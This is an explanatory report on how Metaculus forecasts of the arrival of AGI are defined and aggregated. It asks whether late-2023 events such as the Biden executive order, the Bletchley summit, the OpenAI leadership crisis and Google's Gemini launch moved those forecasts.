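# Metaculus forecasts of the arrival of AGI, October to December 2023

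## What did Metaculus ask about AGI, and how is its median date computed?

Metaculus is a public forecasting website. Its users estimate how likely future events are, the site pools their estimates into one forecast, and each user earns a score once the outcome is known. The physicist Anthony Aguirre, the astrophysicist Greg Laughlin and Max Wainwright founded it in 2015. It resembles a betting market, but users state probabilities directly instead of trading. Some of its most cited questions are about when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive. AGI is roughly a machine that can reason and solve problems across the range of tasks that people can. Writers on AI usually quote the forecast as a single date.

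Metaculus had more than one AGI question, each with its own definition, and the way it combines forecasts can make a question's median date jump without any news or stay the same despite major news. The last three months of 2023 brought an unusual amount of AI news that might have moved these dates. President Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October, and governments met at Bletchley Park in England on 1 and 2 November to discuss the risks of advanced systems. OpenAI's board removed its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November, and he was back by 22 November. Google announced its Gemini models on 6 December.

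### What a forecaster submits

A Metaculus user answers a yes-or-no question with a single probability and a date question with a probability distribution, a curve that is higher over the dates the user thinks more likely. According to *Chimeric forecasting* (2022), a study that collected pandemic forecasts on the site, the slider under the graph has a square at the curve's median and a circle on each side, at the 25th and 75th percentiles. Dragging the square moves the whole curve earlier or later, and pulling the circles apart widens it. A user can combine up to five curves. Someone who thinks that present methods will either work soon or fail might put one hump in the late 2020s and another around 2060.

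Metaculus combines all forecasters' probability curves into one, called the community prediction. The median is the date by which this curve gives a 50% chance that the event has happened, and the interquartile range runs from the 25% date to the 75% date. In July 2025, the curve for Metaculus' *When will we have transformative AI?* (2023) gave a 25% chance by 19 August 2029, 50% by June 2037 and 75% by May 2059, with 11.1% on dates after 2100. The median was about eight years after the lower quartile and 22 years before the upper one. AGI forecasts tend to have this long tail into the distant future, so the single most likely year can fall well before the median.

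A headline median does not show that tail. The blog post *Metaculus and medians* gives an example from the 2022 monkeypox outbreak, when the site's headline forecast was about 248,000 infections but the same distribution gave a 10% chance of 4.95 million or more. The post treats this as less of a problem for arrival dates, where the median is a more natural focus, though the tails still matter.

### Three questions, three definitions

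The weak AGI question (number 3479) is the oldest of the three. Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, opened it on 18 January 2020. Its background text cites surveys of AI researchers whose answers ran from 2040 to well past 2100, and invites forecasters to narrow that spread. The full wording survives in Our World in Data's *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020). A single system has to do four things, all of them easy for a typical college-educated person:

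- reliably pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, in which judges converse in text and try to tell the machine from a human;
- score at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, a test of working out what an ambiguous pronoun refers to;
- reach the 75th percentile of human students on the full mathematics section of an SAT, the US college entrance exam, working from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data;
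- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and standard controls, and explore all 24 rooms in the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play.

The system must also be "unified". For example, it should be able to explain its reasoning on an SAT problem or report on its progress during the game. This rules out a collection of specialised programs presented as one system. The question resolves on either a direct demonstration or a "confident credible statement" from the developers that an existing system can do all this. If people dispute a case, the question's author and two AI experts he chooses decide by majority vote. The answer is the date when someone first publicly describes the system and its capabilities, so a laboratory could have such a system for months before that date.

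Forecasters were quoting these same four tests in March 2023. In the comments on *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* (Leong, 2023), one reader asked why anyone was still forecasting weak AGI when Microsoft had already claimed "sparks" of AGI for GPT-4. Erich Grunewald replied that forecasters were predicting when the question's specific resolution criteria would be met, whatever its title suggests. David Mathers added that the criteria are technical benchmarks that people presume go along with what they really care about, and that they don't themselves require anything transformative, such as the automation of all labour. Some of the conditions are also oddly specific. One involves a 1984 video game, and the question could stay open for years after the arrival of a model with far more practical value than a good player of that game, just because no one had tested the model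 on it under the stated limits.

The general AI question (number 5121) has stricter criteria. The version described here is a March 2026 copy on Longterm Wiki's page *Metaculus AGI Question*. The system must pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, which can include text, images and audio files, with judges instructed to ask difficult questions and unmask the machine. Given suitable robotic hardware and human-readable instructions, it must assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4 or something equivalent. It must average at least 90% across all the tasks in MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues. It must also reach a set level of "top-1 strict accuracy" on APPS, a collection of programming problems. This measure counts a problem as solved only if the system's first program passes every test case. Each task need only be one that "at least some humans"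 can complete.

The 2026 copy includes at least one change made after 2023. Its model-car item links to a web page archived on 9 January 2025, so Metaculus must have edited that item on or after that day. An earlier wording survives in part in *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of the question on the play-money prediction market Manifold. There the question could resolve in any of three ways, whichever came first: a demonstration of all the criteria, a credible statement by the developers, or a majority vote of a committee made up of the question's author and two AI experts. In the 2026 text, Metaculus's administrators judge whether a Turing test was well designed. Metaculus acknowledges in its current FAQ that editing an open question can hurt the scores of people who have already forecast on it, and prefers clarifications that add detail without changing the meaning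 much. We can safely say that forecasters in 2023 faced the same four types of test, but the detailed terms of each are less certain.

The transformative AI question, written by will_aldred and Matthew Barnett, appeared on 8 November 2023. It is about AI's effects on the world, whereas the two older questions are about test results. Longterm Wiki summarises the target as AI that can speed up scientific and technological progress to a degree that would otherwise take decades, but the resolution criteria may be narrower. The question had 155 forecasters by July 2025, compared with roughly 1,700 on the weak AGI question in October 2025.

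A sentence that begins "Metaculus predicts AGI by" could therefore refer to any of three different events. If two articles give different dates, that may be only because they cite different questions.

### From many curves to one date

Metaculus published two kinds of combined forecast in 2023. The Metaculus Prediction gave more weight to users with good track records, but *Forecasting skill of a crowd-prediction platform* (2023) notes that the site usually hid it while a question was open. For the AGI questions, which were all still open, the public figure was the community prediction. It does not depend on track record, so a newcomer's first forecast counts as much as a veteran's submitted at the same time.

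What does count is recency. Metaculus keeps only the latest forecast from each user, lines these up from oldest to newest, and gives later places in the line more weight. For a date question it then averages the curves themselves, using those weights. *Assessing Human Judgment Forecasts in the Rapid Spread of the Mpox Outbreak* (2024) contains the general form of such an average:

f = π₁f₁ + π₂f₂ + … + π_M f_M

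Here f₁ to f_M are the curves of the M forecasters, and the weights π add up to 1. The mpox researchers used equal weights in their analysis. Metaculus gives the nth-oldest forecast a weight proportional to e^√n. It computes the median and quartiles from the combined curve f.

That exponential formula comes from a version of the rule written before 2023. *Analysing Individual Contributions to the Metaculus Community Prediction* (2023), which nikos wrote as a Metaculus employee, still described the figure as a recency-weighted median, and the current FAQ lists the same steps in the same order. The formula very likely applied throughout late 2023, but no dated statement from those months confirms the exponent, so the numbers below rest on the assumption that it was unchanged.

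Take a question with 1,000 forecasters. The newest forecast has weight e^31.6 and the oldest e^1, a ratio of about twenty trillion to one. Summing the weights gives these shares:

| Newest forecasts, out of 1,000 | Share of total weight | Share under equal weighting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 15% | 1% |
| 42 | 50% | 4.2% |
| 100 | 81% | 10% |
| 200 | 97% | 20% |

When a question has 1,000 forecasters, the older 500 forecasts together carry less than 0.01% of the weight, so in practice the median reflects the latest one or two hundred. Individual forecasts matter far more on a small question, where the newest of 50 has about 8% of the weight.

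Metaculus has also called the community prediction a "time-weighted median", but as a Metaculus employee explains in *Wisdom of the crowd vs the best of the best*, a forecast loses weight when other people forecast after it, regardless of its age in days. A forecast can lose much of its influence within a week on a busy question, or keep it for a year on a quiet one.

### Why the date can move by itself, or fail to move

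Suppose 900 people each forecast a 30% chance that AGI arrives by the end of 2032. The community prediction for that date is 30%, so the median date is later. A newspaper then mentions the question, and 100 new people each forecast 60%. The newcomers have 81% of the weight, so the combined chance becomes 0.19 × 30% + 0.81 × 60%, or about 54%. This moves the median to before the end of 2032, although none of the original 900 changed their forecasts. With equal weights, the combined chance would have risen only to 33%.

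The median could make the same jump without any new forecasters. Suppose the 100 optimists had forecast years earlier, and their forecasts had almost no influence by now because so many others were more recent. If they returned and entered exactly the same curves (Metaculus now has a button for this, which it calls "reaffirming"), the median would move just as far.

The community prediction can also change when forecasters leave, even if nobody changes their mind. In an example in the current FAQ, Alex gives a yes-or-no question 80% and Bailey gives it 60%, so the community prediction is 70%. Cedar joins at 20% and it falls to 60%. Bailey then withdraws and it falls to 50%. Metaculus now also withdraws old forecasts automatically, by default after a tenth of the question's lifetime, but this has little effect on the weak AGI question. Its listed dates run from 2020 to 2200, so a tenth of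 its lifetime is 18 years.

A burst of news is likely to change who submits forecasts. A jump in the median during the OpenAI crisis could therefore reflect regular forecasters revising their views, or new forecasters who already expected AGI earlier or later than the regulars did. It is impossible to tell which from the median alone without the individual forecasts, or at least a count of the new forecasters.

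A flat line is just as hard to interpret. If nobody enters a forecast for a week, the community prediction stays the same, whatever happens that week. If some people react to an event by moving their curves earlier and others by moving them later, the median can stay the same while the interquartile range widens. A large revision by one forecaster can also leave the median unchanged, as when someone moves their best guess from 2070 to 2050 but still gives only a 5% chance that AGI will arrive before the community's median date.

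The community forecast can also anchor individual forecasters. They could see the current median and quartiles as they set their sliders, according to *Forecasting skill of a crowd-prediction platform*. nikos recalculated the community forecast on yes-or-no questions with each user removed in turn. He found that a prediction close to the community's could have a surprisingly large effect, probably because it made the community forecast "a bit more sticky" and slower to update. He also found the weighted median "a bit jumpy at times". Forecasts on date questions combine whole curves, so they should jump less, but he did not test them.

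Any claim that an event moved the median therefore needs, at minimum, readings from before and after the event. The obvious source is the history graph on each question's page, but Metaculus completely rewrote its site in 2024, and the announcement of the new version lists changes to the forecast plots among the improvements. Whether Metaculus also recalculated the old curves is unknown. Under its rules, a withdrawal leaves past values unchanged, which is some reassurance, but that rule does not cover a change of software. A figure that someone wrote down in November 2023 is therefore better evidence of what the site showed that month than the same point on today's graph.

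## Did the executive order, the Bletchley summit or the OpenAI crisis move the forecasts?

There is too little data to show whether any of these events moved the AGI forecasts. Neither the weak AGI question nor the general AI question has known readings from both just before and just after any of them.

The last clear figures before the quarter come from the summer. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* gave a median of January 2026 for the weak AGI question, which then had 747 forecasters, and October 2031 for the general AI question. The Lifeboat Foundation reposted the article under the same title on 18 July 2023, so the figures date from that day or somewhat earlier. A year before, the medians had been October 2042 and mid-2057, and The Decoder thought progress in language models was probably the reason for the change. A shift of a few months in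 autumn 2023 would be small by comparison, and a rough reading of the forecasts could easily miss it.

### The readings from October to early December

The only known figure from these weeks is approximate. Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who campaigns on the risks of AI, wrote that the time left to weak AGI on Metaculus had "plummeted from 20 years to 3 in just 18 months". *2023 in AI predictions* quotes the remark and gives November 2026 as the date the three years end, so he presumably wrote it in November 2023. The exact day is unknown, so he could have written it before or after Altman's removal.

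| Period in 2023 | Weak AGI median | General AI median | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 18 July (baseline) | January 2026 | October 2031 | The Decoder |
| 1 to 29 October | no known reading | no known reading | |
| 30 October to 2 November (order and summit) | no known reading | no known reading | |
| 3 to 16 November | no known reading | no known reading | |
| 17 to 22 November (OpenAI crisis) | no known reading | no known reading | |
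| 23 November to 5 December | no known reading | no known reading | |
| November, day unknown | about 3 years away | no known reading | *2023 in AI predictions* |

Tegmark's figure is weak evidence of any change in the forecasts. Three years from November 2023 is literally November 2026, ten months later than the July median. But he may just have subtracted 2023 from 2026, so the median could have been any month in 2026, including January, the July figure. Most of the fall he described had already happened by the summer. People also tend to quote Metaculus when its number is striking. A commenter on the list complained that it was full of short timelines, and the compiler agreed that there was probably a selection effect.

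Two undated figures do not reliably fill the gaps. The description of VictorLi's Manifold market *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* gives a weak AGI median of 18 October 2025. The market's creation date is unknown, but the figure would fit the spring of 2023, when forecasters were already discussing a median about two years away. A copy of the weak AGI page by Anthony has a median of 14 October 2026 and 1,581 forecasters, more than twice July's number, and dates from well after the quarter. Combining these figures with the July reading to show the date slipping by a year would require guessing their order.

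The median forecast for weak AGI was March 2026 in a reading from about 8 December, only two months later than the July median. The autumn's events therefore probably had little lasting effect on it, unless their effects cancelled out. The median could still have moved by a year in November and then returned.

### The executive order and Bletchley

President Biden's order of 30 October required companies training the largest models to notify the government and share the results of their safety tests. At Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November, 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration on the risks of advanced AI. Several leading companies also agreed that governments should help test new models before release.

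Measures like these could push an arrival date later. Since the weak AGI question uses the date of the public announcement, two months of government tests before a company described a qualifying system would delay the answer by two months. The order and the summit seem unlikely to have caused a much longer delay by early 2026, because neither limited the size of models or stopped anyone from training one.

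The median forecast for the general AI question was about eight years away, which left far more time for reporting duties to grow into something stricter, such as licences. If forecasters expected the executive order to slow AI development, its effect should have been larger on this question. However, there is no reading for this question between the start of October and Gemini's release.

Some forecasters may have taken the same news as a reason to expect AGI sooner, since a government summit could suggest that officials thought AGI was near or had information that the public lacked. Others may not have updated their forecasts because they had expected regulation for months. An unchanged median could result from a mix of these reactions.

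Surviving public discussion from the following weeks gives some reason to think that informed people expected little from the executive order or the summit. *What the chaos at OpenAI says about the future of the industry* (*Columbia Journalism Review*, 30 November 2023) quotes the technology analyst Benedict Evans, who thought that the failed coup at OpenAI might matter more than all the government AI forums of the previous six months combined. Evans was writing about the industry, not a Metaculus question, and no known dated comment on the AGI questions mentions the order or the summit.

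The effects of the executive order and the Bletchley summit would be hard to separate even with a full daily history of the forecasts. The events were two days apart, and forecasters who check a question once a week would have reacted to both at once. The transformative AI question then opened on 8 November, which gave people another reason, unrelated to either event, to think about their AGI dates.

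### Altman's removal and return

OpenAI's board removed Altman on Friday 17 November, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The company's president, Greg Brockman, quit. On Sunday night the board appointed Emmett Shear interim CEO (Robison, 2023, *OpenAI names Twitch cofounder Emmett Shear new interim CEO*). Microsoft then announced that Altman and Brockman would run its new AI research unit.

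By 20 November, 667 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to follow Altman to Microsoft unless the board resigned, according to AllSides' *Hundreds of OpenAI employees threaten to follow Altman to Microsoft* (2023). One of them was Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, who sat on the board that had fired Altman. Good Morning America's *Hundreds of OpenAI workers threaten to leave after Sam Altman ousted* (2023) put the number at 725 or more the next day. By 22 November Altman was back and his replacement, Shear, was out after three days, according to Taylor's *Emmett Shear lasted just 72 hours as Sam Altman’s replacement* (2023).

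For an AGI forecaster, the most direct worry was delay. OpenAI had built GPT-4, so if it had collapsed, anyone forecasting AGI around 2026 would have had reason to add some months. The length of the delay would have depended on where the staff went. SemiAnalysis, a firm that tracks the chip industry, estimated in *Microsoft Swallows OpenAI's Core Team* that Microsoft was buying more than 400,000 AI chips for 2024, and that one of OpenAI's next training machines, in Arizona, would have over 75,000 by the middle of that year. If the team had moved to Microsoft nearly intact, it would have lost time to legal work and new offices but would still have had enough hardware.

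The crisis could also have brought AGI closer by weakening the people at OpenAI who wanted to go slowly. Evans took this view, and CJR quotes him as saying that the drama "came from trying to slow down AI, and instead it will accelerate it". Sutskever and Helen Toner, a director who favoured caution, both left the board.

The crisis was not clearly a setback for AI safety, because Altman and Brockman also lost their board seats and the new board agreed to an investigation of the firing. In *Mantic Monday 12/4/23* (2023), a review of prediction markets published on 4 December on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander suggested that without the firing, Altman might have taken full control of the board and turned OpenAI into an unconstrained business. He still thought the pessimistic reading was stronger, since the companies were back where they started and now resented people who worried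 about safety.

A forecaster could therefore defend a later date, an earlier one or no change. By 22 November most of the reason for a later date had gone, because the staff had stayed and Altman had his job back. Anyone who forecast a later date on the 20th and didn't update it would have left an outdated forecast in the community prediction.

### What forecasters were answering that week

Metaculus users did respond to the crisis, mostly through new questions about OpenAI itself:

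| Question | Opened | Forecasters | Final forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will Altman and Brockman start an AI company or join a competitor before 2025? | 18 November | 130 | 0.1% | No |
| Will most of OpenAI's board leave before 1 December? | 20 November | 59 | 93% | Yes |
| Will OpenAI's staff fall to 600, 300 or 100 before 1 January 2024? | 20 November | 32 | unknown | No to all three |
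| When will Altman and Brockman's new team release a model or feature? | 21 November | unknown | none | Annulled on 29 November |
| Will Altman return as chief executive before 2026? | unknown | 179 | 99% | Yes |

The final percentages are weak evidence of what people thought during the crisis. Metaculus' *Will the majority of OpenAI's Board of Directors leave the Board* (2023) took forecasts until 30 November, more than a week after the deal that brought Altman back, so some of its 93% could come from people who had already read the news. The problem is worse for Metaculus' *Will Sam Altman and Greg Brockman start a new AI company* (2023), which stayed open until the end of 2024, so its 0.1% reflects forecasters' views thirteen months after the crisis. The 99% for Metaculus' *Will Sam Altman return to OpenAI as CEO before 2026?* has the same problem.

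The questions are more useful as a record of what worried people. Two of them, both written by a user called RyanBeck, match the ways the crisis could have delayed AGI. *Will OpenAI have fewer than the following numbers of employees* (RyanBeck, 2023) asked how far the company might shrink. A day later, he treated the move to Microsoft as settled and asked when the new team would release something, in *When will Sam Altman and Greg Brockman's "advanced AI research team" release* (RyanBeck, 2023). Eight days after that, the question was void. On Kalshi, a US exchange where people bet real money, *OpenAI new CEO by December 2024?* (Kalshi, 2023) opened on the afternoon of 20 November and closed less than 42 hours later, with Altman the winner.

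These counts also show that enough people were on Metaculus that week to move the AGI median. If the recency weighting formula was unchanged and the weak AGI question still had about 750 forecasters, the newest 36 forecasts held half the weight. If all 59 people from the board question had also updated their weak AGI forecasts, they would have held about two-thirds of the weight. The number who did is unknown, and forecasters may well have preferred a question that closed in ten days to one that could stay open for years.

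Alexander's review describes the new scores, leaderboards and medals that Metaculus introduced at around the same time, which separated a user's accuracy from the number of questions answered. Regular forecasters who returned to old questions because of the new scores could have moved the AGI medians without reacting to the events at OpenAI.

The review also includes a Manifold chart on Altman's job that tracked the firing, the failed first attempt to bring him back and the successful second one. The version embedded in the blog seemed to show his chances sliding gradually from October, but on Manifold itself the line was flat until the day of the firing and then collapsed. Alexander attributed the difference to a bug. A reader who saw only the embedded chart might have concluded that traders anticipated the firing, and an old AGI graph could mislead in the same way.

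### Q* and the reason for the firing

On 22 November Reuters reported that an OpenAI project called Q* might have played a part in Altman's removal. Reuters's anonymous sources said the system could do basic mathematics without outside help. Some observers took this as a sign of real logical reasoning, and so as a large step towards AGI. CJR notes that several other sources soon doubted that Q* was a great leap or that it had anything to do with the firing.

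If OpenAI's directors had fired a successful chief executive because of something they had seen in the laboratory, outsiders would have had good reason to think that AGI was closer than it looked. That possibility had a clearer bearing on AGI dates than any of the autumn's earlier news. A boardroom quarrel alone would not have been evidence of what the company's models could do.

Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 40% chance by the end of 2026, and would raise that to 70% on learning that a real breakthrough had led to the firing. If she thinks there is a 10% chance that this happened, and would otherwise stay at 40%, her new forecast is 0.1 × 70% + 0.9 × 40%, or 43%. If she thinks there is a 50% chance, her new forecast is 55%. (The numbers are invented.) How much she should have changed her forecast therefore depended largely on why the board had acted, a question people were also betting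 on.

The largest Manifold market on the question had drawn about 1.7 million units of the site's play money by 4 December. Its early prices were nearly useless because anyone could add an answer, and users added near-duplicates such as "being dishonest" and "being manipulative". Prices had settled by the time of Alexander's review. Apart from "we won't know", the leading answers were all versions of one explanation, that the board thought Altman was manipulating its members to get rid of Toner. Traders in a second market, where the answers were mutually exclusive, also favored this explanation and gave little support to the idea that OpenAI had discovered AGI. Astral Codex Ten reports that traders thought the Q* project existed, was not a breakthrough and had played no part in the firing. Shear had also said when he took the job that the board had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement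 about safety.

A forecaster who trusted these market prices should have treated the crisis as weak evidence about AGI dates and changed their forecast very little. But the prices deserve only limited trust, because the traders could not see inside OpenAI and were betting play money on what the markets' creators would eventually decide from public information. The traders' view that Q* had not caused the firing has held up better than their view that it was no breakthrough. Reuters later linked Q* to the project behind o1, the reasoning model that OpenAI released in September 2024, and similar models went on to drive much of the progress in mathematics and programming.

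Even a forecaster who expected that might have kept the same date for weak AGI. Better mathematical reasoning would help with the SAT test, but a system would still have to play *Montezuma's Revenge* and pass the Turing test. In an undated comment on VictorLi's market, one trader cited *Montezuma's Revenge* and the requirement for a single unified system as the reasons for betting against weak AGI by the end of 2025.

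Traders commenting on another Manifold market, *Will OpenAI hint at [read description] or claim to have AGI*, were more interested in who would get to announce AGI. Under OpenAI's rules, its board decides when the company has reached AGI, and Microsoft's licence does not cover such a system. On the day of the firing, one trader pointed out that the board had shrunk from six members to four, who would now make the decision. After the new board took over, another trader expected it to require stronger grounds for claiming AGI, since Microsoft had gained influence and would lose access to any system the board declared to be AGI. This matters for Metaculus because a developer's credible statement can settle the weak AGI question. But OpenAI defines AGI as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work, which is far more than that question requires. The company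 could therefore report that a model had passed all four tests without calling it AGI.

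## Did Gemini bring AGI, as Metaculus defined it, closer?

Gemini brought AGI, as Metaculus defined it, only slightly closer. The weak AGI and general AI questions have eight tests between them. Google reported a result on just one, the MMLU exam, and even that may not have met the criterion.

Google announced Gemini 1.0 on 6 December 2023 in three sizes. Google's technical report, *Gemini*, describes Ultra as the most capable, Pro as cheaper and faster to run, and Nano as small enough to run on a phone. The public could try Pro the same day through Google's chatbot Bard, according to *Google DeepMind releases Gemini* (Bouchard, 2023), a post on the effective altruism discussion site EA Forum. Ultra, which produced most of the headline results, was not yet available, so outsiders could not check its scores.

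Google also published a video that it made by prompting Gemini with still frames and written text, though the model seemed to be chatting in real time about what a camera was showing it. Bouchard called the video impressive, then added a warning on 8 December that it was potentially misleading. The AI blogger Zvi (2023) also updated his post, *Gemini 1.0*, to say he had not fully appreciated "how fake" the demonstration was.

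### How the models stood on each test

The table compares GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra on each test, using results from 2023.

| Test | GPT-4 | Gemini Ultra | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Weak AGI question** | | | |
| Turing test, Loebner type | no known pass | no known result | No |
| Winograd schemas, 90% | 87.5% | no known result | Nearly |
| SAT mathematics, 75th percentile, fewer than ten SATs in training | score high enough, training data undisclosed | no known result | Unproven |
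| *Montezuma's Revenge*, all 24 rooms | no known result | no known result | Unknown |
| **General AI question** | | | |
| Two-hour adversarial Turing test | no known pass | no known result | No |
| Model car assembly | no known result | no known result | No |
| MMLU, 90% on average | 86.4% or 87.3%, depending on method | 83.7% or 90.0%, depending on method | Disputable |
| APPS interview problems, 90% at first attempt | 18.3%, on only three problems | no known result | No |

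GPT-4 was already close to passing some of the weak AGI tests. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, commented under Bouchard's post on 10 December that GPT-4V, the version that accepts images, probably met the Winograd and SAT requirements. He thought it could plausibly pass the *Montezuma's Revenge* test too. He may have been slightly optimistic about the Winograd test, since OpenAI reported that GPT-4 scored 87.5% on WinoGrande, a harder version of it.

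The SAT requirement was harder to settle. A commenter called JWS had pointed out on 8 December that AI companies train on almost everything they can collect and rarely disclose it, so nobody could show that a model had seen fewer than ten SAT exams, as the question required. Greenblatt suggested using an exam written after the model's training data ended. JWS replied that this would change the question, because the limit was there "in black and white". Greenblatt agreed, and said this changed his view of how soon the question might resolve but also made him think the criteria were poor. Oddly, the rule makes a model less likely to qualify if a company trains it on more of the web, even if that improves the model.

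They also disagreed about the Turing test. JWS thought language models were close to the worst possible systems for it, and cited an experiment by Jones and Bergen at UC San Diego in which ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s, sometimes did better than they did. Greenblatt thought the result would depend on how skilled the judges were and whether anyone trained a powerful model specifically to pass. He thought the Metaculus question could therefore resolve without stronger models, or stay open because nobody ran a serious test.

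Gemini came somewhat closer to handling the format of the general AI question's Turing test, in which people can send images and audio files. Google had trained its models on text, images, audio and video together. But handling an audio file is much easier than passing as human to a hostile judge for two hours, and no known result shows Gemini doing that.

Assembling the model car was probably the furthest off of the four tests. A single system must pass all four, so the arrival date depends on the one that takes longest. If a forecaster expected the model car test to take until 2031, a perfect MMLU score in 2023 was almost no reason to choose an earlier date.

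### Did 90% on MMLU count?

Google's headline claim was that Gemini Ultra was the first model to beat human experts on MMLU, scoring 90.04% against their 89.8%. The general AI question required an average of 90%. The older wording in *When will the first general AI system be devised* also required at least 75% in every subject. A blog post on Longterm Wiki quotes the same condition, and it very probably still applied in December 2023, although it is missing from the March 2026 copy of the question.

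Ultra's score depended heavily on how Google ran the exam. Google gives these results:

| Method | Gemini Ultra | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Five examples, then an immediate answer | 83.7% | 86.4% |
| Most likely answer, no written reasoning | 84.0% | 84.2% |
| 32 reasoning chains, majority vote | 85.0% | about 87.3% |
| 32 reasoning chains, vote only when enough agree | 90.0% | 87.3% |

In the standard method, the tester shows the model five sample questions with their answers, then asks the real question. For the headline figure, the model instead answered each question 32 times, writing out its reasoning each time. If enough of the attempts agreed, Google used their shared answer; otherwise, it used the answer to which the model assigned the highest probability without writing out any reasoning. Google chose the required level of agreement separately for each model, using a validation set.

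Most of Ultra's gain came from that fallback. A plain majority vote raised its score by one point, from 84% to 85%, and the fallback added five more. Suppose the attempts disagreed enough to trigger the fallback on a fifth of the questions (an invented share). The fallback changes only those answers, so to add five points overall it must have scored 25 points higher than the vote on that fifth. On the other four-fifths, the vote must have scored 7.5 points higher than an immediate answer. Written reasoning therefore helped Ultra on questions where its attempts agreed, but hurt it on the rest.

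Google's product page put Ultra's 90.0% next to GPT-4's 86.4%, with a note that the prompting methods differed. When both models were prompted the same way, Ultra led by 2.8 points with 32 chains of thought and trailed by 2.7 points with five examples. Zvi noted in his review that Ultra gained more from the elaborate method but had a worse baseline.

The method probably does not disqualify the score, because the criterion doesn't specify how to prompt the model and the voting procedure picks an answer without using the answer key. A bigger problem is that Ultra cleared 90% by only 0.04 points, or roughly six of MMLU's about 14,000 test questions. The criterion's "mean accuracy across all tasks" could also mean the average of the 57 subject scores rather than the share of all questions answered correctly. These two figures can differ because some subjects have many more questions than others,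 and with so small a margin, the choice between them could decide whether Ultra passes 90%.

The criterion also requires at least 75% in every subject, which can't be checked from Google's results table because it gives only one overall MMLU figure for each method. Ultra could have scored 50% in one subject and still averaged 90.04% if its average in the other 56 was 90.8%. The headline result therefore arguably met the required average, but it is unclear whether it met the minimum in every subject. The five-example result clearly failed the criterion.

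Outside testers also got lower scores than Google did for Pro, the one large Gemini model they could use. *An In-depth Look at Gemini's Language Abilities* (2023) measured its MMLU score at 65.2% with five examples, while Google had reported 71.8%. The study measured GPT-4 Turbo, a newer version of GPT-4, at 80.5%. Differences in test procedure can evidently shift an MMLU score by several points, far more than Ultra's margin.

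Metaculus users forecast Gemini's MMLU score before the launch. Metaculus' *What MMLU benchmark score will Google DeepMind's Gemini model have on release?* (2023) opened on 27 October and resolved on 6 December, with nine forecasters and 16 comments. Neither the community prediction nor the official answer is known, so it is unclear whether the score surprised the forecasters. Nine people are also a small sample, and if the recency weighting formula was unchanged, the newest forecast alone had about 22% of the weight in the community prediction.

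An older Metaculus question, *When will AI achieve competency on multi-choice questions across diverse fields* (2020), has a community median of 28 July 2025 from 86 forecasters, but the forecast itself is undated. If it was made after the launch of Gemini, then Gemini's 90% score had not been enough to settle the question, though the question's exact criteria are unknown.

### AlphaCode 2 and the programming test

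The same day, Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, announced AlphaCode 2, a programming system built on Gemini. The *AlphaCode 2 Technical Report* (2023) estimates that the system did better than 85% of human entrants on Codeforces, a site that hosts programming contests. That percentage measures something different from the 90% on APPS in the general AI question, so the two can't be compared directly.

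AlphaCode 2's Codeforces percentile can't be compared directly with the APPS criterion, because the percentile ranks a system against people, while the criterion measures only the share of problems solved. AlphaCode 2 solved 43% of 77 contest problems, which put it at the 85th percentile because most entrants did worse.

AlphaCode 2 also had far more attempts than the criterion allows. For each problem it worked as follows:

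1. Several fine-tuned versions of Gemini Pro wrote up to a million candidate programs.
2. The system ran each program on the example test in the problem statement and discarded those that failed, about 95% of the total.
3. It grouped the remaining programs, about 50,000 on average, by how they behaved on new inputs, and kept the ten largest groups.
4. Another fine-tuned Gemini Pro model chose the most promising program in each group.
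5. The system submitted up to ten programs, and the problem counted as solved if any of them was correct.

The APPS criterion counts only the first program. With 100 samples per problem instead of a million, AlphaCode 2 only matched the original AlphaCode, which solved 25%, and a single sample would presumably have done worse. But Codeforces contests may be harder than APPS's interview problems, its middle level of difficulty, so AlphaCode 2's APPS score could have been higher than 43%. A Codeforces score can't be reliably converted into an APPS score.

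AlphaCode 2 was built only for programming, so even a high APPS score would not have made it the single unified system that the question requires. Google DeepMind also described it as too costly to operate at scale.

Direct APPS results from that autumn were far below 90%. In *CodeChain* (2023), which tested a way for models to revise their own code, GPT-3.5 solved 19.4% of interview-level problems unaided and 28.1% with the method. GPT-4's score rose from 18.3% to 55.0%, but on only three interview-level problems. The top entry on Papers With Code 2's *Code Generation on APPS*, from November 2024, is still below 90%, at 65.2%.

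### How much should Gemini have changed a forecast?

JWS argued that Gemini should make people expect AGI later. Google had released a model worse than GPT-4 and promised a better one for the following year. If Gemini had been a massive leap, people would have moved their forecasts earlier, so a disappointment should move them later.

Greenblatt agreed about the direction but thought the change should be small. He argued that a mild disappointment had been likely, while a huge leap had been unlikely and would have justified a much larger change. He added that a model notably but not wildly better than GPT-4 should also have changed forecasts only a little.

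A simple example with invented numbers shows why he was right about the asymmetry. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 40% chance by the end of 2030. She thinks there is a 10% chance that Gemini will be a huge leap, which would raise her forecast to 67%. Her forecast today should equal the average of the forecasts she might hold after the launch, weighted by how likely each is. Otherwise she already expects to change her mind in a particular direction and should do so now. If y is her forecast after a disappointment, then:

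0.1 × 67% + 0.9 × y = 40%

This gives y = 37%, so the disappointment lowers her estimate by only three points, whereas a leap would have raised it by 27. If she had thought a leap was 50% likely, the same calculation would give y = 13%, a fall of 27 points. How much someone should update therefore depends on how much they had expected from Gemini.

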